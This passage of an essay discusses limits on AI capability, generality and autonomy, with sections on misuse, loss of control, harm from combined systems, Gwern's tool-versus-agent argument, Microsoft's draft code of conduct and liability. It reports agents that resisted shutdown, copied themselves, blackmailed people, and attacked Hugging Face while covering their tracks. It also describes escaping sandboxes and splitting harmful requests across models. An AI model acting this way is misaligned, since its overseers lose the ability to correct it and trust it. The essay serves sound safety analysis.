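In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading specialist AI tools for biology and put 13 in their highest category of concern about misuse. Most of the 13 were fully open, so their developers couldn't control who used them. General models aren't clearly safer. The Singapore group reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their general models could help someone make a biological weapon. A specialist tool usually takes some expertise to operate, which gives modest protection,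 but a general model can supply part of that expertise.

Image editing is a more common example. The Singapore group reports a large increase in incidents in which people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, partly because capable open models are so easy to get. These systems don't need to plan or act on their own. The useful limit here is to remove the specific ability to produce such images.

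Limits on autonomy matter more for cyberattacks, where much of the work is trial and error. An attacker who must carry out each step by hand can attack fewer targets than one who can leave an agent running. A model is also often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. A developer that offers only the chatbot therefore makes misuse somewhat harder, although the chatbot could still explain a vulnerability.

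Limits on what an open-weight model knows are likely to last longer than limits on what it may do. Someone who downloads the model can leave out an approval step, a content filter or a sandbox, because these belong to the software around it. Filtering the training data limits what the model knows, and the Singapore group considers it the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model.

### Loss of control

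The case for limits is strongest for loss of control, because all three limits help prevent it. The Singapore group gives the example of a future self-driving car that drives better than any person. The car would be highly capable and autonomous, but the group thinks the risk of losing control of it would be negligible, because it could do so little apart from driving. It might still kill a pedestrian, but that would be an ordinary error, which people would deal with by testing and improving the car.

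Evidence about general agents is less comforting. In controlled experiments, some have tried to avoid being shut down, copy themselves to other computers or blackmail people, although only under specific circumstances. Outside the laboratory, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The limits are meant to prevent such behavior, but nobody compared these agents with narrower versions of themselves, so the cases don't show how much a limit would have helped.

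The three limits also depend on each other. Sandbox software has flaws, and a model that is excellent at finding them might escape, though a weak model won't. The stronger the model, the less a developer can rely on limiting its autonomy alone. Human approval has a similar weakness, since a very capable model may propose plans that its reviewer can't evaluate.

This is a good reason to limit generality or capability as well when the stakes are high. It is also the most expensive advice to follow in this area, because the systems people most want to buy are strong, general and increasingly autonomous.

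### Harm from combinations

Even a group of systems that each work correctly can do harm together. Navigation apps are a familiar example, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel into a city by two routes. Each route has a motorway, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow bridge, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The first route crosses its bridge before the motorway and the second crosses its bridge afterwards. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone needs

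45 + 2,000 ÷ 100 = 65 minutes.

Then the apps discover a side street that leads from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second and takes almost no time. Drivers can now cross both bridges and avoid both motorways. Each driver saves time by switching, until all 4,000 have done so and the journey takes

4,000 ÷ 100 + 4,000 ÷ 100 = 80 minutes.

A driver who went back to a motorway would need 85 minutes, so nobody does. Every app has recommended the fastest route available, yet everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before, a result called Braess's paradox. Someone inspecting a single app would find no fault, because each app is working correctly. The apps aren't autonomous either, since the drivers make every turn themselves.

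Someone can also misuse AI by splitting a harmful project into questions that each look harmless and putting them to different models, or to one model on different days. A strong model that refuses dangerous requests might answer the difficult but innocent-looking questions, while a weaker model without safeguards answers the rest. Each developer has limited its own model sensibly, but neither can see the whole project. Developers could detect some of this by comparing requests across accounts and companies, but that would reduce users' privacy.

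The Singapore group worries that errors can spread from one agent to the next and that a team of agents is only as secure as its weakest member. It also points out that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars. Composite systems of the kind Aguirre favours therefore need tests of the whole as well as of each part. Tests of the whole are much harder to design, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts.

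### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if people could agree on the right limits, they would still have a reason to remove them later. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems restricted to giving advice will lose out to agents, because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts from the principle that the slowest step in a process limits its speed. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and six minutes to review. If AI writes it a hundred times faster, writing takes 0.6 minutes and the whole job falls from 66 minutes to 6.6, which is ten times faster. Without the reviewer, the job would be 110 times faster than the original. The company therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI gets better.

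At some point the person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

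The other half of the argument is that an agent, with enough training, should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer. It can also choose what to find out next, which may be a huge advantage. Suppose researchers are looking for the dose at which a drug starts to work, and each test only shows whether one dose is high enough. If they have to choose ten doses in advance, they can narrow the answer down to one of 11 intervals. If they choose each dose after seeing the last result, they can halve the range every time and narrow it down to one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 intervals.

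#### What has happened since

The economic prediction has held up well. Developers released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. By early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to the Singapore group. AI companies also use AI to help oversee other AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems won't stay tools. It gives the same explanation as Gwern, that making them agents is good business and users want it.

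The Singapore group reports, however, that doubts about whether agents are reliable and secure are keeping companies from adopting them more widely. A company that can't trust an agent with its customer database may keep a person in charge for purely commercial reasons.

The prediction about learning is harder to judge. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no actions. Some researchers conclude that large predictive models will keep doing most of the intellectual work, with agents as a fairly thin layer on top. But people connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of getting access in 2020, so a predictive model doesn't stay a tool for long. Developers now also train their strongest models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

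Many of Gwern's examples of useful agency are harmless in themselves. A network that chooses which part of an image to examine, or which examples to learn from next, makes decisions without needing access to anyone's bank account. Trading programs act far faster than a person could approve, yet firms can restrict what they trade and how much. Companies are under strong pressure to remove people from each decision, but that doesn't force them to leave agents unrestricted. Hard limits on an agent's actions slow it down much less than human approval does, and they may be the kind of limit most likely to survive competition.

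### Changing the incentive

Some companies say they will accept weaker performance in exchange for control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. They must also treat any violation of the code as a failure, so an agent that finishes its task by breaking into another system has still failed.

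Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot." He told Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Microsoft would use its code of conduct to train its models after six weeks of public comment. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

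A large company has at least written down that performance comes second, which is some evidence against Gwern. But the draft code only restricts how Microsoft's models should behave, and training has to make them behave that way. It doesn't make the models narrower or weaker. The real test of Microsoft's commitment will come when a model that follows the code loses customers to one that doesn't.

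Law could make it easier to choose limited systems by requiring every competitor to do the same. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of a rare disaster, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Liability, by contrast, changes what is profitable.

Suppose a company saves $50 per case by removing a human reviewer. One case in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs somebody else $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 per case. If the reviewer would have caught 60% of these mistakes, removing the reviewer adds $60 of expected harm per case. The company will keep the reviewer if it has to pay for the harm, and otherwise it will remove the reviewer to save $50. But if the reviewer would have caught only 20%, the added harm is $20, and even a company that pays for all of the harm should remove the reviewer. Liability therefore preserves human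 oversight only where the oversight prevents more harm than it costs, which is arguably how it should be.

The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect on the worst risks, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Knight Capital had a strong financial reason to control its program, since its own money was at risk, but it still didn't limit the program properly. An American rule already required brokers to put risk controls between their software and the market, and regulators fined the firm $12 million in 2013 for breaking it. The rule allowed autonomous trading but required a limit on what the programs could do.

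### The setting around the model

Safety engineers would say that Knight's program was only part of the problem. In their view, safety is a property of the whole system of software, people, procedures and incentives, and a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. The Singapore group similarly wants developers to design an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings for safety, as well as its model. It also wants organisations to have clear procedures for reporting incidents and raising concerns.

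By this standard, a simple model improves safety only if people use the opportunities it gives them. Staff can learn its blind spots, a hospital can adjust it to its own patients, and an engineer can work out in advance which inputs will make it fail. A hospital that buys a readable risk score but shows its nurses only a red or green light uses none of these opportunities.

To use a simple sepsis model well, a hospital would first have to test it on its own past patients, counting only the warnings that came before anyone had started treatment. It would choose a threshold that produced no more alerts than the nurses could answer, and it would show the reasons beside each score so that a doctor could see when a reason was out of date. Somebody would need the authority to switch the model off on the cancer ward if it did badly there. The hospital would also have to keep looking for sepsis in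 patients the model had rated as low risk, to find out which cases it was missing.
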